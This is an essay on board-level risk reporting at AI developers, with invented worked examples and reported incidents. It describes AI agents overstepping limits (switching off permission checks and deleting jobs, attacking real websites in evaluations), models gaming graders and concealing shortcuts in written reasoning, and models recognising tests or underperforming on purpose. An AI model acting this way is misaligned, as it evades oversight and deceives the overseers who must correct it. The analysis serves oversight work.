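The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are also to announce a timetable for their technical controls by that date, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. By then, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of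 AI accord on Thursday*.

The committee may not have much to review at that first meeting. The minimum standards are due the same day, and if a company hires its auditors at the deadline, they will have had a month at most. Stan notes that the auditors have no fixed date for finishing their work. The committee might reasonably use the meeting to decide what it wants to receive from then on.

The Accord leaves the content of the reports almost entirely open. The four commitments do not specify how often the reports should come, how long they should be or what they should measure. They set no limits and no deadline for managers to tell the committee about a problem. One company could meet them with a two-page table and another with several hundred pages of test results. The controls concern the behaviour and abilities of models, so a committee could comply fully with the Accord without seeing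 any compute contracts.

### California and the European Union

Some developers also have legal duties to report. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risk from internal deployments. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what would count as a violation. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every quarter.

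SB 53 mostly lets companies design their own governance arrangements, as long as their frameworks describe them. Its one direct requirement concerning the board is that a large developer must tell its officers and directors, at least once a quarter, what employees have disclosed through its anonymous reporting channel and how it responded. A director whom an employee accuses does not receive that disclosure. Anthropic's quarterly updates on possible breaches closely resemble these reports.

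In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and a report on the safety and security of each model. They must usually update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The Code is more specific than SB 53 about who is responsible for what. It calls for somebody to oversee the management of serious risks at board level or in another suitably independent body, and gives a risk or audit committee as an example.

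Williams and Freund think the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports are broadly consistent with both sets of rules. That should save some work, but the rules do not prescribe a form of report for directors. Regulators need enough detail to check whether a company has done what it promised. A non-specialist director has to decide whether the company should carry on as it is, and so needs to see what has changed since the last meeting and how close the company is to a limit.

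By early 2027, a developer could be preparing quarterly summaries for California, model reports for Brussels, a long public risk report and papers from a new auditor. If the board secretary simply forwards all of them, the directors will have far more to read than Blue Bell's directors did, but they could still miss the one result that matters.

### Templates for companies that use AI

Most published templates for board reporting on AI are for companies that use AI rather than develop it, such as a bank that screens loan applications with a supplier's software. They typically cover which AI systems are in use, who is responsible for each, what personal data it handles, whether its decisions are biased and what happens if the supplier fails.

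These are sensible questions, and an AI developer should answer them about its own office software too. But the templates tend to be written for companies that use models somebody else made and tested. They usually have no line for a training run that could produce a dangerous ability, a capability threshold that the next model may cross, or what a model can do with its access inside the company that is building its successor.

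A bank's template might also miss financial risks to an AI developer. For a bank, an AI contract is normally a modest operating cost that it can cancel or let lapse. A developer's compute contract, worth billions of dollars, could bankrupt the company, but the template might record it as one more supplier contract, and the directors would not see the risk.

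## Listing the exposures and choosing units

An AI developer has to list its exposures before anybody can draft a report for its directors. Risk managers call this list a register. It should cover every exposure, including each training run, deployment and compute contract. The register may have hundreds of lines, and the directors need to read only the few that go into their report. But they can't set a limit on an exposure that nobody has listed.

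The worked examples from here on concern one invented AI developer, and all its figures are invented too.

### What one entry holds

Each entry has six parts. This entry covers the contractors who talk to the fictional developer's models and rate the answers, so that engineers can use the ratings in training.

| Part of the entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Activity | Contractors hold conversations with the newest model and rate its answers |
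| Size | 3,000 people, 2 million exchanges a month |
| Possible harm | A contractor gets help with making a biological weapon |
| Who would bear it | The public |
| Safeguard | A filter that blocks dangerous biological answers, last tested on this platform on 4 May |
| Owner | Head of data operations |

A treasurer rarely needs the fourth part, because a manufacturer's financial losses fall mainly on the company, its shareholders and its lenders. Losses on a compute contract also fall mainly on these groups, and the register can give the contract's size in dollars. In the contractor entry, however, the people who would be hurt have no dealings with the developer and may never have heard of it.

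The register needs a separate entry for each way of reaching a model, because a single entry per model would hide differences in safeguards. For example, customers may reach a model through an app with every filter on, while staff reach the same model through an internal tool with none.

Models that never leave the company also need entries in the register. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes internal models as typically more capable and less constrained than public ones. Evaluations need entries too, since they can affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the cases involved US government sites. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but a register that left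 out evaluations as harmless would have missed these cases.

### Checking the register against other records

If managers compile the register by asking each team what it is doing, it will include only what the teams remember and choose to declare. Treasurers have the same problem, and auditors deal with it by asking the banks. An AI developer can check the register against records that staff keep for other reasons, such as running the machines, controlling access and paying bills. Somebody who did not compile the register should do the checking.

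Computing logs can reveal undeclared training runs. The software that allocates chips in a data centre records who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. The checker adds up the chip-hours for the quarter and subtracts those of every training run, evaluation and deployment in the register. Suppose 4% of the hours are left over at the invented developer. They could come from thousands of small failed jobs, or from one experiment that improved a model enough to need new safety tests. The total doesn't show which, so the company should set a size above which the checker must match every job to an entry. The checker can also compare the logs with the cloud provider's invoices, because the provider charges for the hours whatever the staff called the job.

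Access credentials, which are the passwords, accounts and digital keys that let a person or program use a model, can reveal undeclared deployments. The security team can export a list of active credentials and the models each one gives access to, and the checker can compare it with the register. Any credential that belongs to no declared deployment, or that gives access to more models than its register entry allows, needs an explanation.

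Anthropic had a problem of this kind in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling firms, whose workers rate and correct models' answers, exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that for about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned about it from an outside tip.

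Payments can reveal undeclared contracts and suppliers. The checker looks for a contract with each supplier the company paid during the quarter, and then for an entry covering what the supplier does. A payment to an unfamiliar data centre might lead the checker to computing that the company's logs don't cover. This check misses contracts on which the company has paid nothing yet, so the checker also needs the lawyers' list of signed agreements.

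All of this depends on the developer having kept records. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose use of AI the company did not log. The employee gave an open-ended task to an agent, a model that works by itself, on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion. It believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

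Anthropic was also slow to discover that models in its cybersecurity evaluations had attacked real websites. According to a congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, the first of three incidents occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The company therefore learned of these exposures through a tip, an accident and a competitor's announcement, but it might have found at least some of them sooner by routinely comparing records.

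### Eleven months without the filters

The most instructive omission concerns contractors like those in the invented entry. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate them. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges, which works out at roughly 400,000 a day.

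The cause was a single flag on the platforms' traffic, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging. If a contractor asked for something dangerous, the filters didn't stop the answer and no system recorded an alert. A manager who looked for alerts from these platforms would have found none, and might have concluded that everybody was behaving well.

Outside firms had vetted the contractors. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), summarising Anthropic's account, reports that many of those firms could not have screened out even a low-level attacker. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the firms.

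After learning of the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 conversations. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations might have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

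This is fairly reassuring about the contractors. Most of the conversations were also short, and Anthropic thinks an attacker would need help over weeks or months. However, the model could have missed something, and it could only search the transcripts that Anthropic had kept. The episode is much less reassuring about the register, because Anthropic inferred an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

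The figures also suggest an easy test of the filters. Some of these people had the job of provoking dangerous answers, so working filters should have raised plenty of alerts. Seeing no alerts was a reason to check whether the filters were on.

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) came out while the filters were off for contractors. It rated the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe with known types of chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible". The published text lists the main groups who could use the models without filters: one life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, US government users with security clearances, who had their own version, and a few hundred other people with exemptions. It does not mention the contractors, of whom there were about 50,000. Anthropic later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback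 platforms as a risk surface" and corrected the rating to "low".

Suppose a director had received a one-page report every quarter with the line "filters active on all customer products". Apart from the approved exemptions, the line could have been true throughout, because the contractors were not customers and the platforms they worked on were not products.

A better line would start from everyone who can reach a model. It might give the number of exchanges the filters checked last month, out of all exchanges anyone had with the company's models. The total has to come from the systems that run the models, because the filters' records will omit exchanges that did not pass through them.

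Of the three comparisons, the one with payments would probably have led a checker to the platforms, since Anthropic must have been paying the firms that supplied the contractors. But it would not have shown that the filters were off, because somebody would have had to send a test request through the platforms and see whether the filters blocked it.

### Harms that nobody has listed

Comparing records can help find missing activities, but no log lists the ways an activity could go wrong, so staff have to think of those themselves.

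For misalignment, Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models, and groups all other pathways into a remainder. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) claims, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient", that the risk in this remainder is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a commentary posted on the online forum LessWrong, calls the argument unsatisfying because it amounts to the company having tried its best to think of pathways. Mowshowitz objects that a company's success with eight dangers it has listed and prepared for shows little about a ninth.

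Hacking is already hard to classify. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* identifies it as the largest cause of changes in the document, yet hacking is not one of the report's main categories of catastrophic risk and has no chapter of its own. A register should probably have a place for harms that came up during the quarter and fit no existing category, with a named owner who must either assign them to a category or propose a new one.

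### How banks have fared

Banks have been trying to compile complete registers for much longer. During the 2008 financial crisis, many large banks could not quickly add up what they would lose if a particular trading partner failed, because their divisions kept separate records. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published principles on risk data, known as BCBS 239. Under these principles, a bank should, among other things, be able to gather all its important risk data across the group, reconcile it with its accounts and other sources, and do this quickly in a crisis.

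The Basel Committee expected the largest banks to comply with its principles for effective risk data aggregation by 2016. Seven years later, its *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) covered 31 of them. Only two fully complied with all the principles, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee report on implementing principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023). The Basel Committee said every bank had more work to do to reach or maintain full compliance.

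This test is demanding, because a bank with a complete list can still fail by reporting too slowly. But these banks had large budgets, regulators who kept pressing them, and exposures already measured in money. An AI developer is younger and has fewer old computer systems to connect, but its activities change faster and it has had far less practice.

Directors should therefore assume at first that the register is incomplete. They can ask how much remained unexplained after each comparison, such as the 4% of chip-hours at the invented developer, and whether that amount is shrinking. They can also ask what the company found during the quarter that should already have been in the register.

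### Putting a price on everything

The second assumption behind a treasury report is that the exposures share a unit. A compute contract is already in dollars. The risk that a model helps someone develop a biological weapon is usually converted to dollars as an expected loss, which is the chance of the harm multiplied by its cost.

The estimated cost of the Covid-19 pandemic depends heavily on the dollar value placed on a life. In its February report, Anthropic quotes estimates of $13.8 trillion in lost economic output and 7 to 13 million excess deaths. A 1% chance each year of losing that much output gives an expected loss of $138 billion a year, without counting the deaths. Valuing each life at $1 million would add $7 trillion to $13 trillion to the cost of the pandemic, while valuing it at $10 million would add $70 trillion to $130 trillion, far more than the lost output. Lives have no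 market price, and it isn't obvious that a company's board has any right to choose one for people outside the company. Losing control of an AI system is even harder to price, because people disagree about what would happen next.

The probabilities are just as uncertain. For a catastrophe involving a new kind of biological weapon, Mowshowitz reports that the estimates Anthropic uses range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, and considers even the upper figure too low. If the harm were only as large as the output lost to Covid, the expected loss over a decade would be between $690 million and $276 billion. Someone would then have to decide how much of that loss to attribute to an AI model, since an attacker might have succeeded without one.

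Even if the directors had reliable figures, expected loss could mislead them:

| Invented exposure | Chance in a year | Harm if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds after a service failure | 1 in 2 | $20m | $10m |
| Help with a catastrophic attack | 1 in 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10m |

By this measure the two exposures are equally serious. But the company could pay the refunds out of a year's revenue, whereas it could never pay for the attack. Experience would also help the company correct its refund estimate, because it would pay refunds about five times in ten years. The attack would almost certainly not happen in ten years, even if its true chance were 1 in 10,000, so the directors could not tell from a clean record that the estimated expected loss was ten times too low.

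The comparison gets worse if managers count only what the company can lose. If the company were worth $50 billion, its shareholders could lose no more than that in an attack that did $1 trillion of harm. The company's own expected loss from the attack would be $500,000 a year, and the refunds would look twenty times as serious. This is a good reason for the register to record who would bear each harm.

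### Ratings and coloured grids

Words such as "low" avoid these calculations, but they can be hard to interpret. Mowshowitz points out that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium". The Next Web quotes a review by one of Anthropic's own models, which says that senior people at the company argued both for and against raising the misalignment rating in August. A rating can also refer to different risks. Anthropic distinguishes between the risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models, and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A director needs to know which of these the word describes.

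Many companies rate risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each square has a colour, usually on a scale from green to red. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a matrix can give the more alarming colour to the smaller of two risks.

A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one because each square covers a wide range of chances and losses. Suppose a matrix calls a yearly chance below 10% "unlikely", one from 10% to 50% "possible", and any loss between $10 million and $1 billion "serious". It marks unlikely serious losses green and possible serious losses amber. A 9% chance of losing $900 million is then green, with an expected loss of $81 million, while an 11% chance of losing $11 million is amber, with an expected loss of about $1.2 million. A board that dealt with amber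 risks first would start with the risk whose expected loss is about 67 times smaller.

Cox found that the problem is worst when less likely harms tend to be larger, and that a matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. An AI developer's exposures probably follow this pattern, because small failures are frequent and the possible catastrophes have never happened. Cox measured risks by their expected loss, which has the faults already described, but the ranking in this example would be hard to defend by any measure.

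There is still a reasonable case for crude ratings. When the highest estimate of a probability is 400 times the lowest, as with new biological weapons, a dollar figure may give directors a false impression of how much anyone knows. A rating can also reflect doubts that are hard to quantify, as Anthropic's misalignment rating did in August. Including those doubts in an expected loss would have required somebody to make up a number. A non-specialist director can also easily notice that a word has changed since the last meeting and ask why.

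Ratings would be more useful if the board agreed beforehand what each word meant. At the invented developer, "low" might mean that the staff who know the subject best put the chance of the harm below 1 in 1,000 a year. That estimate could still be wrong, but the directors would know what the rating meant.

### Separate scales

Instead of using a common unit, a report can measure different harms on different scales. The invented developer could use dollars for financial losses and numbers of people for deaths and injuries, in steps of ten, a hundred, a thousand and so on. For loss of control, it could report what a model is able to do without a person's approval and how long staff would need to stop it. On each scale, managers would give both the likely outcome and the worst one they consider plausible, so that the report would still show a possible catastrophe even if its probability was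 small.

A drawback of this is that the AI developer's directors cannot combine all the lines of their report, as the manufacturer's directors could with their treasury report. They can still combine the financial lines, for instance by setting a fall in revenue against the payments due on a compute contract, but they cannot add either of those to a number of possible deaths.

Directors may also have to compare the scales when they make a decision. Suppose releasing a model with weaker filters would bring in another $200 million but raise the chance of serious harm to the public. If the report uses expected loss, much of that decision has already been made by whoever chose the price of a life, and if it uses a matrix, much depends on whoever drew the bands and picked the colours. Separate scales leave the choice to the directors, who can record in the minutes what they accepted and why.

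## The page on training runs

Directors have the most influence over a training run before it starts, when they can still ask for a smaller run or more tests. During the run, they can ask managers to pause it. After it ends, the company has a new model, and the directors can only influence who uses it. The page on training runs should therefore cover each run before, during and after training, with the same six lines each time.

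This is the page for the invented developer's latest run. All its figures are invented.

| Line | Before the run | Halfway (day 30) | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and cost | 72 million chip-hours, $180m | 36 million so far, $90m | 80 million, $200m |
| Expected abilities | Longer coding tasks; test score of 33 to 40 | No change to forecast | Forecast too low |
| Score on dangerous-capability test (limit 50) | 30 (last model) | 34 | 41 |
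| Incidents | 1 open from last run | 3, of which 1 open | 5, of which 1 open |
| Changes to training method | More data on long tasks | None since the plan | 1 unplanned: penalty for shortcuts |
| Who can stop it | Head of training | Head of training | Head of safety can block internal use |

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. In the dangerous-capability test, the model attempts 100 tasks that an attacker would need to do, and its score is the number it completes. The board allows a score of up to 50 under the present safeguards. A real page would have several such tests, for cyberattacks, biological weapons and so on.

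### Cost and expected abilities

The cost line shows that the run cost $20m (11%) more than planned, and a director can ask why. If the engineers had to repeat a week's work because of faulty chips, the overrun is an ordinary expense. If they extended the run because the model was still improving, the company may have built a more capable model than the one the directors discussed.

The cost of a training run is not a reliable measure of its danger. Bigger runs have usually produced more capable models, but better methods can also produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and found that the company's models were improving faster than before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using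 AI to speed up its own development?*. A board that looked only at the cost of each run could have missed the change.

The same article reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October. At that rate, a quarterly page could list two finished models at once, including one whose plan the directors had never seen. The "before" column is useful only if managers send it when the plan is ready, even if the next meeting is weeks away.

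The line on expected abilities is the least reliable. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes how the company tracks one overall measure of its models as they improve. Nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which value of that measure. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" from the next stretch of progress, but he does not know what they will be and acknowledges that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

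Directors should still ask for a written forecast with a range, so that they can compare it with the result. The invented developer's staff expected a score of 33 to 40, and the model scored 41. One narrow miss means little, but if the next two forecasts are also too low, the directors will know to expect higher scores than the staff predict.

### How long the headroom lasts

The new model scored 41 against a limit of 50, which leaves 9 points of headroom. The last model scored 30 a quarter earlier, so the score rose by 11 points in three months. At that pace, the remaining 9 points will last 9 ÷ 11 × 3 months, or about two and a half months. The next quarterly report is three months away, so the company could go over the limit before the directors next see the page. They will need a way to hear about it between meetings.

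Suppose the testers try the same model again, but let it run its own programs, give it more time and rewrite the instructions. It now scores 47, which leaves 3 points of headroom, or about three and a half weeks at the same pace. The headroom shrank because the testers learned more about what the model can do, while the model itself stayed the same.

This calculation assumes that the better tools would have helped the last model just as much. If the last model would still have scored 30 with them, the real rise was 17 points in a quarter, and the headroom will last just over two weeks. The testers can find out by retesting the last model with the new tools. They should do this whenever they change the test, or the directors won't know whether a rise came from the model or the testing.

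Scores also rise unevenly between reports, mostly when a new model arrives, so the date of the next run matters as much as the average pace. A director can roughly estimate the next model's score by adding the last rise to the present score. Another 11 points would take it to 52, or to 58 if the starting point is 47. Either way, the next run would probably take the company over its limit, and the board should discuss that before approving the run.

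### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model completes 41 of the 100 tasks, it can do at least those 41. Its failure on the other 59 shows only that it could not do them with the instructions, tools and time it had in that test. An attacker might give it better instructions, more tools and more time, so a score is better understood as a lower bound on what the model can do.

AI developers have repeatedly found abilities in a model after training it. Pachocki describes development as building a model first and then using techniques to bring out what it can already do. GPT-4, for example, turned out to be good at working through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI then developed that ability on purpose, which led to its reasoning models. Nobody could have predicted from GPT-4's first test scores how strong those models would be.

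The conditions of a test can also hide progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress and found that three had sped up. The fourth had not, possibly because its test gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Companies have recently trained their models for less restricted work. A board that received only the fourth measure would have seen steady progress and missed the acceleration in the other three.

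A score can also be too high, because the model saw the answers during training or cheated. Even real success in a test may not carry over to real work. A study in METR's *Notes* looked at programming changes that AI agents had written and that passed an automatic test, and found that the people in charge of the software would have rejected roughly half of them. A score of 41 may therefore overstate how much an attacker would be helped. But this doesn't cancel out the risk that the testers have missed something, because the two errors may not be the same size.

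The page should state next to the score which tools the model had, how many attempts it had, how much computing it used per task, and when somebody last tried to improve on the result. An entry such as "41, basic tools, one attempt" is short enough for a board paper, and a director can then ask what would happen with ten attempts.

### Whether the past pace is a guide

The headroom calculation relies on the fourth assumption behind a treasury report, that the past is a fair guide to the next period. Two analyses METR published in November 2026 suggest that this assumption can fail badly for AI models.

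The first analysis used figures from OpenAI. Most of the computing in a training run traditionally goes into pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data to predict the next token, a short piece of text. OpenAI tests each model on code from its own systems that it has kept out of the training data. The model's score is called the log-perplexity, or loss, and a lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%. A model that scores 0.76 gives it about 47%. OpenAI reports that its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, although the improvement in prediction seems modest.

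*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the loss of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates and fits two straight lines. From 2022 until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

In early 2026, getting from 0.80 to 0.76 would have taken nearly two years at the old pace, but about three months at the new one. The two-year estimate would have rested on several years of consistent data, which is more than many treasurers have when they forecast cash.

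The reasons for the change are less clear. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the work. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks two years of delayed research may have produced results all at once, in which case the steep part might not last. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that the shape of the graph comes from OpenAI's method of measurement. He doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of test data.

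Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the break in 2026 does not appear in two broader measures of what models can do. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers. A board would therefore do well to see both loss and test scores, and to be wary of a page that has only one.

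The second analysis, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. They relied partly on an index that combines many tests into one scale. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main result, that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

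METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and that one using models from all developers was 1.4. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team did not fully agree. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but Anthropic's directors can ask for the full version.

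Anthropic's doubling of pace may instead have come from training its models to reason at length, a technique OpenAI used earlier. A commenter in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in late 2026, notes that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models also doubled in 2024, when the company began this training. This explanation seems plausible, and it would make a third doubling less likely. But it would not have helped a director who used Anthropic's progress before October 2025 to predict the following year.

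Vague wording can hide how close a company is to an important figure. In its public August report, Anthropic conceded that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private version. A director who read only the public wording could not have known whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

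For the invented developer, the simplest remedy is to show how long the headroom would last at several speeds. The last three rows of this table use METR's central estimate for Anthropic and the two outer figures that would not have surprised it:

| Pace of improvement | Headroom of 9 points lasts | Headroom of 3 points lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Same as last quarter | 10.6 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| 1.3 times as fast | 8.2 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
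| Twice as fast | 5.3 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| Three times as fast | 3.5 weeks | 1.2 weeks |

METR measured general ability, and scores on a test of dangerous ability may change faster or slower. The speeds are examples for directors to consider, like the 10% fall in the euro on the manufacturer's page, but are based on a much shorter record. An April 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI compares METR's estimates of how long a task different models can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that for the previous leader, released only two months earlier.

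### Incidents and the power to stop

An incident is anything during a run that the plan did not allow, such as a model looking for the answers to a test in a shared folder. Non-specialists can follow such a description without knowing how training works. The number of incidents is harder to interpret because it depends on how many records reviewers read. The invented developer found five, but if its reviewers read a random 1% of the records, the true number could be about 500. If they read 2% next time and find ten, the model has probably not become worse. The page should give the share of records reviewers read and a sentence on the most serious incident.

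AI agents may be doing some of the checking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded by themselves at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. An agent can usefully watch a run all night, but on these figures it would fail at about one monitoring task in five. A director can ask who or what is watching the run overnight, and how that watcher reaches someone who can stop it.

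On the invented page, the head of training has the authority to pause a run. Pausing is technically easy, because engineers save copies of the model as they go and can continue from the latest one. But the chips cost about $3m a day even when idle, and a pause would delay the head of training's own project. A name on the page shows directors who has the authority, and they can ask when that person last used it and what happened. If nobody has ever paused a run for a safety reason, the company could practise on a small one.

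The power to stop a training run is no longer enough once the run ends. Staff may want to start using the model the same day, and the head of safety must be able to keep it from them until the tests are finished. If the page still named only the head of training, the directors might think somebody was in control of a model that staff were already using.

### The penalty that hid the shortcuts

A change to the training method like the invented developer's unplanned penalty for shortcuts could badly mislead directors. They may be inclined to skip the line on such changes because it looks like the most technical on the page.

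Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Developers also look for shortcuts, in which a model satisfies its grader without doing the task properly. For example, a model might write a program that produces only the answers the grader will check. Developers can discourage shortcuts by penalizing them in training. Suppose the invented developer's engineers accidentally applied their penalty to the written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid some of the penalty by not writing about its shortcuts.

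In 1,000 tasks before the change, the model took 200 shortcuts and openly discussed 180 of them. In 1,000 tasks after the change, it took 180 shortcuts and openly discussed 72. These figures are also invented. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 60%, but total shortcuts fell by only 10%, and unmentioned shortcuts rose from 20 to 108.

If the board's page showed only the shortcuts the model discussed, it might have a chart titled "Shortcuts found in training" with a line that falls from 180 to 72. Every number on the chart would be correct. Nearly every director would conclude that the model had become more honest, and the managers might believe it too. If the chart had a second line for unmentioned shortcuts, the directors would see that line rise more than fivefold and could ask whether the model was behaving better or just writing less about what it did.

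The third and seventh assumptions behind a treasury report fail here. The third is that the measure tracks the risk, but the chart counts only what the model wrote about shortcuts, and that count can fall much faster than the model's actual use of them. The seventh is that what the report measures does not adapt to being measured, but training changes the text that people read to check the model.

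A little training may be enough to change what a model writes in its reasoning. In an experiment described in METR's notes, researchers gave four models a small amount of training in following instructions about their written reasoning. On unfamiliar tasks, the models' average success rate at following such instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, so written reasoning remains useful evidence, but developers have to protect it.

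A non-specialist doesn't need to understand the training method to ask, "Did we reward or penalise the model for anything that we also use to check it?" At the invented developer, the answer would be yes. The page should also give the total number of shortcuts the model took, whatever the model wrote in its reasoning. Staff can estimate this number by inspecting a sample of its finished work.

### Models that recognise tests

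A model can also adapt to being tested if it notices that a situation is artificial, such as a company with only one employee or a password left in an open file. In November 2026, METR summarised a study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor of 19 tests of how models behave and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. OpenAI expects models to become still better at noticing when they are being tested or trained.

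A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. If recognising the test makes it behave better, its results will be better than its conduct in real use. It could also deliberately do worse in a test of dangerous ability, which is another reason to treat the score as a lower bound on that ability.

Suppose the invented developer's model breaks a rule in 1% of the behaviour tests it recognises as tests and 4% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the overall rate is 3.4%. If the next model recognises 60% of them and otherwise behaves the same, the overall rate falls to 2.2%. On a board page with one line for rule-breaking, this would look like an improvement of about a third.

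The page should give three figures: how often the model appeared to recognise a test, how often it broke a rule in those tests, and how often it broke a rule in the rest. Staff can find some cases of recognition by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the page should call the first figure a minimum. Where the company has records of real use, it can compare the model's behaviour there with its behaviour in the tests. A large difference would be a reason to trust the tests less.

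## The page on deployments

A finished model can stay in use for a year or more, in several products at once. The page on deployments should show where the company's models are running on the last day of the quarter and what has gone wrong since the previous quarter's page.

This is the invented developer's page. All its figures are invented.

| Line | External use | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Models running | Two released models | The same two, plus the new model from the latest run |
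| Amount of use | 100 million conversations a day | 60,000 tasks a day |
| What they can reach | Email, files and payment accounts that customers connect | Company code, training data, a purchasing account capped at $10,000 a month |
| Safeguard coverage | Filter checks 98% of traffic | Monitor reviews 70% of tasks |
| Incidents and near misses | 3 and 12 | 2 and 9 |
| Longest time from event to detection | 16 days | 58 days |
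| Longest time from detection to the board | 24 days | 71 days |

On this page, an incident is a failure of a model or safeguard that affected people or live systems, and a near miss is one that could have but didn't.

External and internal use need separate columns because the dangers differ. Some of a company's millions of customers will ask for harmful help. The company knows its staff much better, but the models they use can change its code and perhaps its safety research. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic judged that a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model was more likely to come from internal use than from external use.

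The register includes contractors, who are neither customers nor staff. The invented developer puts them in the external column so that their conversations count towards the coverage figure.

### Which model answers, and what it can reach

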